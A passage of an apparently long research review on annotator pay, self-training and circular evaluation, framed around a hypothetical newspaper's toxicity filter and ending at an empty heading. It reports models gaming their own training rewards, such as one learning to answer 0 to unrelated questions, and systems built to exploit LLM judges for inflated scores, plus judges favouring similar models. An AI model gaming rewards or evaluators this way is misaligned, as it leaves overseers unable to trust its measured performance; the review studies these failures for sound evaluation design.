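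Everyone in the study saw a suggestion, so the study can't separate people who deferred to the AI from people who would have made the same mistake alone. Half the participants could earn an extra £0.75 if their accuracy put them in the top 10%, but the bonus made no meaningful difference. Participants who had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion made fewer corrections. A newspaper that asks annotators to justify every disagreement with its filter could discourage disagreement in the same way, even without a bonus.

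A model can also influence the answers people give before they see its prediction for an item. Glickman and Sharot had a new group judge each set of faces, see the biased network's answer, and then decide whether to switch. They switched in about a third of the cases where the network disagreed. Over 300 trials, their initial answers also drifted, from 50% "more sad" before they saw any of the network's answers to 61% in the last block. In the simple model, this is a rise in *h*. Honest annotators who get frequent feedback from a filter may gradually come to share its mistake without trying to match it. The researchers did not train a second network on the new answers.

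### People who leave

Beck and colleagues' results also suggest which annotators the newspaper would drop if it retained them based on their agreement with a reference model. Participants with a more negative view of AI missed fewer of its errors, but they also rejected more of its correct suggestions. Both would lower their agreement with the model.

In *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025), Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues tested the effect of removing the lowest-scoring annotators from two datasets. They ranked annotators with three methods that compare people's labels with one another's. One dataset contained judgments of harmful language by 123 annotators, 19 of them known spammers. The other was a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers, including 40 spammers.

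On the survey, none of the methods classified people more accurately than assuming that nobody was a spammer. On the harmful-language data, two of the three methods helped a little, and accuracy was best when they removed only the lowest 2% to 4% of people. Beyond about 5%, removing more people moved the average labels further from those of the genuine annotators.

Most spammers gave labels that looked like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. The methods often removed genuine annotators with minority opinions instead of spammers. With these methods, the newspaper would lose people who recognise the coded insult and keep some who mark everything "not toxic". *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues more broadly that teams can get high agreement scores by excluding people who disagree, and then mistake the agreement for quality.

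Fleisig and colleagues compared annotators with each other, not with a model, and did not retrain a model on the filtered labels. They considered 22 datasets but found only two that still identified the spammers and had enough labels per question. The 5% limit is therefore a reasonable caution but may not hold for other jobs.

### Models that train on their own labels

If every annotator conforms, the filter in effect trains on its own predictions. Machine-learning researchers do this deliberately when human labels are scarce, and call the predictions pseudo-labels. The main danger is confirmation bias, which *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) describes as a model growing more confident in its wrong predictions and resisting later changes. In *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022), pseudo-labels were about equally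 accurate whether a model started with 5, 10 or 20 genuine labels per category, but accuracy dropped abruptly with fewer than 5.

Some recent methods train language models in a similar way. The model answers a question many times, and training treats the most common answer as correct and rewards answers that match it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, show why extra attempts don't always help. If a model is right on 60% of attempts at a question with two possible answers, a majority vote over many attempts is almost always right. If it is right on only 40%, the majority of 101 attempts is wrong about 98% of the time. The wrong majority is as large as the right one would be, so the model's own answers can't reveal the problem.

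Training can then enlarge a wrong majority by rewarding it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that wrong majorities were much more common on harder questions. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), prolonged training made the reward jump suddenly while accuracy on separate test questions collapsed. In an extreme example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. It had also learned to answer 0 to unrelated science questions, because identical answers always agree.

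Self-training can avoid these failures, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains why it often works surprisingly well. Each training step combines adjustments from many questions. At practical batch sizes, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update still favoured the correct answer on 82% of those questions.

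The effect of the errors depended on whether they pushed the model in the same direction. Randomly switching up to 30% of the correct labels preserved the direction of the update, but switching the same share by a rule based on answer length destroyed it. A model trained on correct answers still ended up ahead of one trained on majority answers.

Scattered mistakes by the newspaper's annotators should therefore largely cancel out, but annotators who conform to the filter all mislabel the coded insult in the same direction, so those mistakes would remain.

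### Does keeping real data help?

Models that generate text or images can decline in a related way, called model collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarizes research showing that when each new model trains on the previous one's output, rare material disappears first and the output later narrows to a few similar patterns. Bias speeds up this decline, according to *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025).

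Critics reply that developers rarely throw away all their old data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that models no longer collapsed when synthetic data was added to the original real data instead of replacing it. The share of real data still shrinks towards zero as synthetic data accumulates, but *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) stresses that avoiding collapse does not require keeping that share above a fixed level.

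The reply has limits. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on the accumulated mixture can still do worse than one trained only on real data. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) shows that well-behaved models can avoid collapse when data accumulate, but that others collapse anyway. *Context Collapse* reports a theoretical result that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Some of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means, since *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* counts at least four phenomena that researchers have called by that name.

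People still write the newspaper's comments, and only the labels pass through the filter. The equivalent of real data is therefore a stock of labels that annotators gave before they were paid to agree with the filter. Keeping those labels protects the newspaper against mistakes that enter later, but not against mistakes the original annotators also made. The table above shows that keeping their wrong labels can slow the correction.

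### Has anyone run the whole loop?

No published experiment seems to have paid annotators for agreeing with a model, retrained the model on their labels and repeated the process. One practical difficulty is that retraining changes the model that later participants see. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) told participants that a system would learn from their feedback, but only simulated the updates to keep the system's performance the same for everyone.

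*A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) gives the closest theoretical account. It describes a hypothetical company that shows people a model's recommendations and trains the next model on their decisions. The next model is better if people improve on the recommendations and worse if they make them worse. The process settles at a stable point where people no longer change the quality of the recommendations. A company that only compares its model with human decisions can't tell whether that point is good or bad.

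Sühr and colleagues tested part of this with 1,408 paid participants, who had to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. The best solution was known for every problem. Participants reached 89% of the best possible value when given recommendations worth 72%, and about 93% when given recommendations worth 92%. The researchers infer that performance would settle at around 92% with repeated retraining.

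This result is encouraging, but the participants who saw recommendations earned bonuses for getting close to the true best solution, and the newspaper can't offer such bonuses without correct labels. Sühr and colleagues also trained their models on optimal solutions rather than participants' answers, so they inferred the effect of retraining without observing it.

*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) describes a complete loop with paid workers, but one that rewarded them for fooling the model rather than agreeing with it. Mechanical Turk workers wrote sentences that either followed from a given paragraph or didn't. They earned a bonus when the model misjudged a sentence and other workers agreed with the original label without seeing it. The researchers retrained the model on the new sentences after each of 20 rounds.

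For the first four rounds, training on sentences written without a model gave better results than training on sentences meant to fool one. By the end, the model trained on sentences meant to fool it made 26% fewer errors on a test set written by experts. Paying workers a bonus for finding a model's mistakes can therefore help correct them over many rounds. The experiment paid no one for agreeing with the model, so it can't show how much damage that incentive would do.

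## Circular evaluation

After each round of retraining, the newspaper will want to know whether the new filter is better than the old one. To find out, it needs test comments with labels it can treat as correct. The evaluation is circular if those labels depend on the filter being tested.

Evaluation can become circular in three ways. The simplest is for a model to judge its own output. In *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026), the language model Qwen2.5-7B added missing facts to a database and then judged whether the evidence supported them. It judged its own additions more leniently than an independent model, DeepSeek-V3, did, but it was not more lenient on another system's additions. The newspaper can also build its filter with the model that later scores it, for instance by asking a chatbot to pick the best of several versions and reporting the chatbot's rating of the winner.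 Finally, the newspaper can test the filter on labels from annotators whom it paid or retained for agreeing with the filter.

The problem with these annotators' labels is easy to miss because people supplied them. The newspaper can truthfully state that humans labelled every test comment and that the filter never trained on those comments, but readers still won't know how the annotators earned their bonus.

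### Human labels that favour the filter

Agreement is symmetrical, so an annotator's rate of agreement with the filter is also the filter's measured accuracy on that annotator's labels. As calculated earlier, a filter that is right on 90% of comments scores 88.4% on annotator A's labels and 95.9% on annotator B's. The score is higher on B's labels because B misses the same coded insult as the filter.

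Suppose the newspaper now builds a better filter, which still gets all 900 ordinary comments right and also recognises 80 of the 100 coded ones. If it recognises them independently of whether A or B does, the results are:

| | True accuracy | Measured on A's labels | Measured on B's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current filter | 90.0% | 88.4% | 95.9% |
| Better filter | 98.0% | 96.1% | 88.7% |

Measured against B's labels, an eight-point improvement looks like a seven-point decline, so the newspaper would keep the worse filter. Paying annotators a bonus for agreeing with the current filter makes this more likely, because it pushes the test labels towards B's.

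High agreement is normally some evidence that a filter is accurate, because honest annotators would agree less with a bad one. If annotators are honest and right 95% of the time, with errors independent of the filter's, they agree with a 90% accurate filter on 86% of comments and with a 70% accurate one on 68%. If 80% of annotators copy the filter instead, agreement rises to 97.2% and 93.6%. If everybody copies, every filter scores 100% regardless of its accuracy.

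The filter can seem to improve when only the annotators have changed. If it misses all 100 coded comments, and 30% of annotators copy it on those comments while the rest err on 5%, it appears to miss about 67. If 60% copy it the next month, it appears to miss only 38, and the newspaper would see the filter's measured accuracy rise by almost three percentage points.

Nobody seems to have measured this effect with annotators who earned a bonus for agreement. The closest experiments show people a model's output and then use their labels to test the model. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, studied parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. They had five experienced student annotators work on 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For each sentence, one student corrected another student's analysis,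 a third corrected the output of a parser called Turbo, and a fourth corrected the output of a rival called RBG. The researchers then scored both parsers against all three sets of labels:

| Labels used as the test | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected human analysis | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Corrected Turbo output | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| Corrected RBG output | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The parsers were equally good on the human-based labels, but each beat the other on labels that started from its own output. Each also gained two or three points on labels that started from the other's output.

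Some of those gains could have been deserved if the parsers had caught human mistakes, so the remaining student compared the labels without knowing where they came from. This student preferred the human-based label 74% to 85% of the time when a reviewer had approved an answer that only one parser gave, but only 52% to 58% of the time when both parsers had given the same answer. The gain from a parser's own quirks was therefore mostly undeserved, while some of the gain that the parsers shared may have been real.

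Schroeder and colleagues found a larger effect with crowdworkers and more subjective labels. They scored GPT-4's answers by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines how many of the correct labels a model finds with how many of its labels are correct. The same answers scored 0.47 against labels from people who had seen no suggestions and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. For one label, about trust in community organisations, the score rose from 0.28 to 0.82.

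A bonus for agreement would give people another reason to accept a model's answers, so it would probably inflate the scores further, but these results can't show by how much.

### A model as the answer key

Researchers who evaluate search engines have studied circularity most closely. Much of their work uses data from TREC, an annual exercise run by the US standards agency NIST, in which research groups run their search systems on the same queries. People then judge which of the retrieved documents are relevant. Judging takes about six trained contractors two to four weeks for a typical task, so it is very tempting to use a language model instead.

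Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, argues against using a model to judge which documents are relevant to a search. A search engine and a judge both predict relevance, so using a model as the judge means treating one system's predictions as correct. No system can then score higher than the model, and a better system loses points when it finds a relevant document that the model had judged irrelevant.

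This can make the best systems look like the worst, as Soboroff and two colleagues showed in an experiment published in 2001. They marked random documents from the submitted results as relevant and rescored the systems. Other researchers later explained why the best systems scored so badly. In one year's data, an average of 11 systems had retrieved each relevant document, but only 3 had retrieved each irrelevant one. A random answer key therefore contained many documents that lots of systems had found, and the best systems lost marks for finding documents that others had missed.

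Soboroff acknowledges that the ceiling also applies to human answer keys. On one hard science question in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, the official answer was B and all four models answered D. The models may share a misconception, or the key may be wrong, and the scores alone don't show which. Soboroff accepts a human ceiling because search engines are meant to serve people. When a model supplies the key, the ideal answer is whatever that model would have given.

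But a ceiling alone doesn't put systems in the wrong order. If the key's mistakes are independent of the systems' mistakes, a better system loses some points but still tends to beat a worse one, just as a mediocre filter can rank annotators correctly. When the worse system shares enough of the key's mistakes, as B does with the current filter, the order reverses. Soboroff's prediction that a new model will score below the old one is therefore certain to hold only when the old model supplied the key.

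Soboroff allows an exception for a judge that has information the systems lack. For example, a model trained on human judgments for the test queries can usefully score systems that had no access to those judgments. The newspaper could give a chatbot a list of coded insults and have it test a filter built without the list. Once the newspaper uses the list to improve the filter, the chatbot loses that advantage.

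### Building a system with its judge

The argument began to matter in practice when Upadhyay and colleagues used an automatic judge called UMBRELA to score 75 sets of results submitted to TREC in 2024. Kendall's tau between its ranking and one based on human judgments was 0.89. Tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They concluded that automatic judgments could replace human ones.

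Clarke and Dietz (2024) disagreed in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, partly because Clarke's team had submitted results designed to exploit an automatic judge. The team collected the top 20 documents from each of 15 preliminary searches and ranked them mainly by GPT-4o's relevance judgments. The submission ranked 5th under UMBRELA's judgments but 28th under those of human assessors. The team's prompt differed from UMBRELA's, so a developer can gain from imitating the judge without knowing its exact instructions.

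Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if everyone did something similar. They re-sorted every system's results using UMBRELA's labels and scored the new rankings with both those labels and human judgments. Re-sorting improved the systems according to the human judgments, but it made UMBRELA a worse way to measure them. Among the top 60, the share of pairs on which UMBRELA and the human assessors disagreed rose from 8% to 18%, and tau fell from 0.84 to 0.63.

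UMBRELA's judgments inflated the scores. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, twelve systems scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's judgments but between 0.68 and 0.72 with human judgments. A developer relying on UMBRELA would have concluded that these systems had almost no room for improvement.

The results for the very best systems are less clear. Tau was −0.40 among the top five after re-sorting, but five systems form only ten pairs, of which the two rankings agreed on three and disagreed on seven. Among the top 20, tau fell only from 0.51 to 0.44. UMBRELA already ranked the strongest systems poorly before anyone built it into them. Re-sorting also made the systems more alike, which would make them harder to rank even with a perfectly independent judge. People had judged only 27 of the 301 queries, and the published comparison had no error bars.

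### Measuring the inflation

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) recommends measuring circularity by scoring the same systems with human and automatic judgments and checking how far the rankings diverge, especially for systems that may have used the judging model themselves. Where people review a model's labels, the paper recommends comparing the results with labels that people made without the model.

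The newspaper can adapt the second test by paying new annotators a flat fee to label the same test comments without seeing the filter's predictions. If the filter scores 96% on the old labels and 88% on the new ones, the difference suggests that the bonus has inflated its score. The new group should exclude annotators the newspaper kept for agreeing with the filter, since they may make the same errors as the filter even when paid a flat fee. Even a fresh group may not know the coded insult, so the newspaper also needs audits with expert labels.

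The most basic precaution is to avoid any judge that developers may have built into the system under test. Dietz and colleagues also suggest hiding the judge's identity and prompt, changing judges from time to time, and keeping human judgments in the evaluation. They propose planting wrong labels and rewarding reviewers who catch them, so that reviewers don't simply approve whatever the model produces. Under that scheme, the newspaper's bonus would reward annotators for justified disagreement with the filter instead of for agreement, as it does now.

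Even a human-made test can become circular if a model can anticipate its contents, so keeping the test secret works only if developers can't guess what is in it. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) modified a report-writing system to exploit an automatic judge. They found that such a system could get near-perfect scores if it knew or could predict parts of the evaluation, such as the judge's prompts or the list of facts that human assessors expected a good report to contain.

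### The case for automatic judges

The high correlations are real, and they matter to anyone who can't spend weeks on human assessment. *Judging the Judges* (Rahmani, Siro and colleagues, 2025) collected 42 sets of automatic relevance labels for the same queries and passages, most of them from eight research teams. Many of the sets ranked search systems in much the same order as human labels did, although some gave higher relevance ratings than others. The newspaper may therefore be able to use an automatic judge to find out which of two filters is better, but not how accurate either one is. Rahmani and colleagues still list circularity as an unsolved problem.

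A judge's ability to rank systems well is also weak evidence that it should be used to set pay. System scores average over many items, so scattered errors largely cancel out, whereas a bonus depends on individual labels. Dietz and colleagues cite research on chatbots in which automatic scores ranked systems perfectly but had correlations as low as 0.12 with human ratings of individual answers.

The most promising recent defence ties the evaluation to source documents and uses a model from a different family, usually from a different developer. In *DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Claude wrote questions and answers based on news articles, and a separate program checked how many of the questions each system's report had answered. For 59 systems at TREC 2025, the resulting ranking had a tau of 0.734 with a ranking based on human-written questions and the same automatic checking. Its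 tau was 0.505 with a ranking for which people both wrote the questions and did the checking. Human-written questions with automatic checking reached only 0.578 against this fully human ranking, so much of the disagreement came from the checking.

Ten of the 59 systems used a report writer called Crucible, which had Llama, another language model, predict the test questions. When Li and colleagues also used Llama to write the test questions, those ten systems scored much higher than they deserved, and the correlation (tau) with the ranking from human-written questions fell from 0.734 to 0.319. They conclude that using Claude and tying the questions to documents protected the evaluation, but they expect the same inflation if Crucible had used Claude. The protection therefore depends on developers not using models from the judge's family, which they are likely to do if the judge becomes popular.

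The evidence for switching model families is also weaker on the strictest comparison, against rankings produced entirely by people. The Llama and Claude versions both had a tau of 0.505 there. The Claude version was clearly ahead only on a form of tau that gives more weight to the top of the ranking (0.383 against 0.287).

Giving the judge source documents may help even when it belongs to the same model family as the system it evaluates. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested whether judges are more lenient towards answers from their own family by planting contradictions between answers and their source passages. The judge then had to check an answer against evidence instead of choosing the one it preferred. The paper concludes that the remaining differences came from how the models wrote their answers and from a mismatch between the labels and the task.

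Toxicity is harder to check this way because no source document shows whether a remark about "those people" is an insult. The newspaper could give the judge the whole thread and a written guideline, but a guideline helps only with insults that somebody has thought to include.

### How much does another model family help?

Developers sometimes evaluate a system with a model closely related to the one that helped train it. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to label the data behind a training reward and Claude 4.5 Sonnet to evaluate the result, and described the two as decoupled. They are different models, but they come from the same company and may still share preferences and mistakes.

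Leaving out closely related models isn't enough either. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025), nine models judged 39 models' answers to difficult questions, marking each answer right or wrong without seeing the correct one. The researchers measured the similarity of two models by how often they gave the same answer, including the same wrong answer, beyond what their accuracies would predict.

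Judge models gave higher scores to models that were more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. The higher scores were partly deserved, because accurate models tend to resemble one another. With accuracy controlled for, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one case, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

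Like Kim and colleagues, Goel and colleagues also found that models made more similar mistakes as they became more capable. The models in these studies are now old, but if the trend has continued, a strong judge from a rival company is less independent than it seems.

Adding more judges has a limit too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. To estimate how many independent judges the panel was worth, Kohli used the formula

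*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. However many similar judges one added, the figure could never exceed 1/*r*, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 91% of the time, but they would have been right more than 99.9% of the time if their errors had been independent. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable minority readings, since Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed, but people also disagree about many toxic comments.

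The error correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured, 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, give a rough idea of what changing families is worth. Suppose the newspaper's filter and its judge are each wrong on 10% of comments. They are then both wrong on a share of comments equal to

0.1 × 0.1 + *r* × 0.1 × 0.9.

When the correlation between their errors is 0.36, the filter and the judge are both wrong on 4.2% of comments, so the judge catches 58% of the filter's mistakes. Using a judge from a different family lowers the correlation to 0.26 and the shared errors to 3.3% of comments, so the judge catches 67%. A judge whose errors were independent of the filter's would catch 90%, so changing the family closes less than a third of the gap.

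The same calculation applies if the newspaper pays annotators for agreeing with one model and uses their labels to test another model, the filter. In the worst case, where every annotator copies the first model, the labels reveal 67% of the filter's mistakes if the two models come from different families. They would reveal none if the annotators had copied the filter itself. But if both models miss the coded insult, the annotators still earn their bonus for missing it, and the test counts the filter's answer as correct.

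Statistical methods can correct an automatic judge's scores using a smaller set of true labels, but they can't remove the need for those labels. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that no such correction can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates.

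## Gold items

The newspaper can pay annotators for right answers on gold items instead of for agreement with its filter. They can't tell gold items from ordinary comments, so they have to read everything carefully to do well.

The most dependable way to make gold items is to draw comments at random and have experienced moderators label them without seeing the filter's predictions. This is expensive, so requesters look for cheaper sources. Jung and Lease (2012), in *UT Austin in the TREC 2012 Crowdsourcing Track's Image Relevance Assessment Task*, made "pseudo-gold" labels from the crowd's own answers. They accepted a label once several workers agreed on it and said they were confident, then based workers' bonuses on how well their answers matched these labels. They collected about 44,000 labels for around $40. But a mistake that most workers make can pass this test and become a gold label.

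Gold items remove the filter's influence on annotators' scores only if the answers and the choice of items are both independent of the filter. The second condition is easy to overlook. In the earlier example, one comment in ten contained a coded insult that annotator A recognised but the filter and annotator B missed. If the newspaper draws its gold items at random and experts label them correctly, A averages 98% and B averages 86.9%, which are their true accuracies. If it uses only comments that the filter gets right, the gold set contains no coded insults. A still averages 98%, but B now averages 96%, and someone who copies the filter gets 100%.

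### How many gold items are enough?

An annotator who is right 85% of the time will not score exactly 85% on a small set of gold items. With *n* items, the standard error of the score is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / *n*).

An annotator who is right 85% of the time will usually score between 75% and 95% on 50 gold items, because the standard error is about 5 percentage points. If the bonus requires 45 right answers, this annotator will get it by luck about 22% of the time, and one who is right 90% of the time will miss it 38% of the time.

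Paying for each correct answer on a gold item reduces the effect of luck. At ten cents per correct answer, the 85% accurate annotator would earn $4.25 on average, with a standard error of 25 cents.

Fifty random items are about enough to tell A from B, because the 11-point gap in their accuracy is roughly twice its standard error. They measure accuracy on toxic comments alone much less precisely. If one comment in ten is toxic, only about five of the 50 will be, and the estimated miss rate for someone who misses 20% of toxic comments will have a standard error of 18 points.

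*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) cites a rule of thumb for tasks such as estimating prices, that the number of gold items should equal the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. By that rule, someone who labels 2,500 comments should get 50 gold items, which adds 2% to the newspaper's bill. Someone who labels 200 should get 14, and the standard error rises to almost 10 points. Gold therefore works best with annotators who stay for a long time.

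### Double or nothing

Annotators paid for each right answer have a reason to guess on items they don't know. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, designed a payment rule that encourages them to skip those items. In their example, the reward starts at 10 cents and doubles for every right answer on three gold items, up to 80 cents. One wrong answer reduces it to zero, and choosing "I'm not sure" leaves it unchanged.

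More generally, the requester chooses a confidence threshold *T*, below which it would rather have no answer. If *M* is the largest possible reward and *G* the number of gold items, the payment is

*M* × *T*^*G* × *s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*_*G*,

where each score *s* is 1/*T* for a right answer, 1 for a skipped item and 0 for a wrong answer. An annotator who answers with confidence *p* multiplies the expected payment by *p*/*T*. This is more than 1 only if *p* is greater than *T*, so answering pays when the annotator is confident enough and skipping pays otherwise.

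The doubling version's 50% threshold would be useless for yes/no labels, because annotators are always at least 50% sure of the answer they prefer. The newspaper could set the threshold at 75% instead. With three gold items and the same top reward of 80 cents, the reward would start at 33.75 cents and grow by a third with each right answer, to 45, 60 and then 80 cents. Answering when 60% sure would cut the expected reward by a fifth, while answering when 90% sure would raise it by a fifth.

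Shah and Zhou prove that the seemingly harsh rule of cancelling the whole reward for one mistake is the only payment rule that meets two modest conditions. The first is that annotators do best by answering when their confidence is above the threshold and skipping when it is below. The second is that someone who gets every attempted gold item wrong receives only the minimum payment.

The rule also discourages random clicking. With three yes/no gold items and a top reward of 80 cents, someone who guesses at random earns 10 cents on average. A rule that adds up rewards for each right answer, with the same maximum, would pay that person an average of 40 cents.

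However, the rule suits short tasks better than long ones. An annotator who answers every comment and is right 95% of the time has an 86% chance of getting three gold items all correct, but only an 8% chance with 50. The newspaper needs about 50 gold items to measure accuracy well, but with that many it would have to offer a very large top reward to make the job attractive. It could instead score small batches separately for pay and combine the results to judge the annotator.

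The rule also assumes that people know how sure they are. Annotator B is confident that the coded comments are harmless, so B won't skip them.

Shah and Zhou tested their approach on Mechanical Turk with nine tasks, from labelling images to transcribing speech. For each task, 35 workers received a fixed amount per right answer, 35 could skip questions and were paid by the multiplicative rule, and 35 could skip but also had to state their confidence, under a version of that rule. Workers who could skip made far fewer mistakes on the questions they answered, and total pay was similar or lower. When several workers' answers were combined by majority vote, the skip option usually reduced the error rate, in many cases by half or more.

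These are impressive gains for no extra money, but the experiment changed the answer options and the payment rule together, so we can't tell how much the rule itself contributed. Shah and Zhou call the results preliminary and doubt that workers fully understood the incentives during such a short task.

### Golden questions for preference data

Gold items are harder to find when annotators compare two chatbot answers, because a careful annotator can reasonably prefer either. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to choose suitable pairs and a contract that uses them.

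The company offers a base payment and a bonus. The annotator then decides how much effort to make, which the company can't see. In one version of the model, the annotator considers a share θ of the items properly and answers the rest at random. The company estimates θ as the value that makes the annotator's choices on the golden questions most likely. It pays the bonus if this estimate passes a test, such as being above a set cut-off.

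Suppose every careful person would give the same answer to each golden question. An annotator then answers correctly with probability θ + (1 − θ)/2, so someone who gets 45 out of 50 right has an estimated θ of 0.8. If the cut-off is 0.7, this person gets the bonus.

This calculation also explains why Liu and colleagues' first of two criteria for golden questions is that the answer should be highly certain. If careful people are evenly split on a question, both careful and careless annotators choose each answer half the time, so the company can't use their choices to measure effort. If careful people split 70 to 30, the company would need about 16 times as many questions to measure the effort of someone with a θ of 0.8 as well as it could with questions that have a certain answer.

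The second criterion is that golden questions should have the same format as ordinary ones. If annotators can recognise the golden questions, they can save their effort for those, since they affect the bonus.

Adding golden questions reduces wrongful failures less than ordinary statistics would suggest. If annotators' effort were fixed, the chance of failing someone who worked hard enough would fall exponentially with the number of questions, *n*. But a more reliable test also lets annotators aim closer to the cut-off with little risk. Liu and colleagues prove that if the company adjusts the contract to keep effort at the level it wants, this chance falls only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*). Going from 50 to 200 questions would reduce it by a factor of about 2.3. They recommend using between a few tens and a hundred questions.

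To find questions whose answers are certain, Liu and colleagues use a reward model, a model trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. For each pair of answers, it estimates the probability that people will prefer the first, and the company selects the pairs whose probability is furthest from one half. The researchers suggest that experts could then filter the selection, but their basic procedure doesn't require it.

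The procedure was checked on six preference datasets with a reward model called Skywork. For the 10% of pairs on which the model was most confident, its choice matched the dataset's label more than 90% of the time in most datasets. The results on five of the datasets are some evidence that people agree with the model. In the sixth, UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated the answers, so agreement there shows only that two models agree.

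The researchers recruited 90 annotators on Prolific and asked them to choose the safer of two chatbot answers to each of nine prompts. Two of the nine were golden questions, and annotators who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 annotators, the golden questions looked like all the others. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added line that identified each as an attention check and named the response to select.

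| Type of golden question | Accuracy on the other seven if both golden answers were right | Accuracy if at least one was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like an ordinary question | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The questions without an instruction separated accurate annotators from inaccurate ones somewhat better, as the theory predicts. But with so few people and questions, this difference could easily be chance. For example, if ten of the 45 annotators in a group missed a golden question, the standard error of those ten people's average accuracy would be nearly five points. The experiment also doesn't show that the bonus made anyone work harder, because everyone could earn the same one.

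### When a model chooses the gold items

Choosing gold items by a model's confidence brings back the dependence on the model that gold items are supposed to remove. A model can give a wrong label with high confidence. For example, the newspaper's filter may classify a coded insult as harmless small talk.

If the newspaper accepts the filter's confident answers as correct, some coded comments will enter the gold set with the wrong label, and annotators will again earn money for missing the insult. If experts check the selection and remove the filter's mistakes, the remaining answers will be correct, but the set will no longer include the coded comments. With 50 such items, the newspaper couldn't tell A from B, since the 2-point gap between them would be smaller than the gap's standard error of 3.4 points. An annotator who copied the filter would get a perfect score and the full bonus.

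The test in Liu and colleagues' experiment had the same limitation. For the seven ordinary questions, they used only pairs on which a reward model gave the dataset's preferred answer a probability above 90%. For both golden questions, a model trained on the same dataset gave the preferred answer a probability above 99.99%. Anyone who copied the first model's choices would therefore have got all seven ordinary questions right. The experiment can show that golden questions identify people who do well on questions that models get right, but it can't show whether this holds for questions that models get wrong.

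A reward model from another developer would help only if it failed on different items, and models' errors overlap even across families. Agreement between people is a safer measure of certainty. The newspaper could have several moderators independently label a random sample and use the comments they agree on as gold items. These comments will be easier than average, so gold scores will somewhat overstate annotators' accuracy on ordinary work. But the coded insult will stay in the set if the moderators know it.

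The newspaper could also add comments on which the moderators overruled the filter. An annotator who copied the filter would get all of them wrong. When estimating an annotator's overall accuracy, the newspaper would have to weight these comments by how often they occur in ordinary work.

### Rare labels

When toxic comments are rare, annotators who mark everything "not toxic" still score high on plain accuracy on random gold items. Jung and Lease avoided this by scoring workers on a measure proportional to recall plus specificity minus 1. For the newspaper, recall is the share of toxic comments that an annotator marks "toxic", and specificity is the share of harmless comments they mark "not toxic". An annotator who always gives the same answer scores zero, as with the chance-corrected score described earlier.

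Another remedy is to use equal numbers of toxic and harmless gold items. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite research by Le and colleagues in which an even mix of labels in the gold set produced the best results. The newspaper could also estimate more precisely what share of toxic comments an annotator misses, because using 25 toxic items instead of five would reduce the standard error from 18 percentage points to 8.

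A balanced gold set changes which answer earns more, though. Suppose an annotator thinks there is a 20% chance that a comment is toxic, or odds of 1 to 4. If half of the gold items are toxic but only a tenth of ordinary comments are, the odds are nine times as high when the comment is a gold item, or 9 to 4, so "toxic" is the better answer. An annotator who understands this will flag every comment that has more than a 10% chance of being toxic. Paying by recall plus specificity creates the same incentive even with a random gold set.

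A newspaper that sends flagged comments to a moderator may accept that, but one that deletes them automatically probably won't. The second newspaper can still use a balanced set and give more weight to each right answer on a harmless gold item, up to nine times as much if it wants plain accuracy.

### Leaked gold and how to replace it

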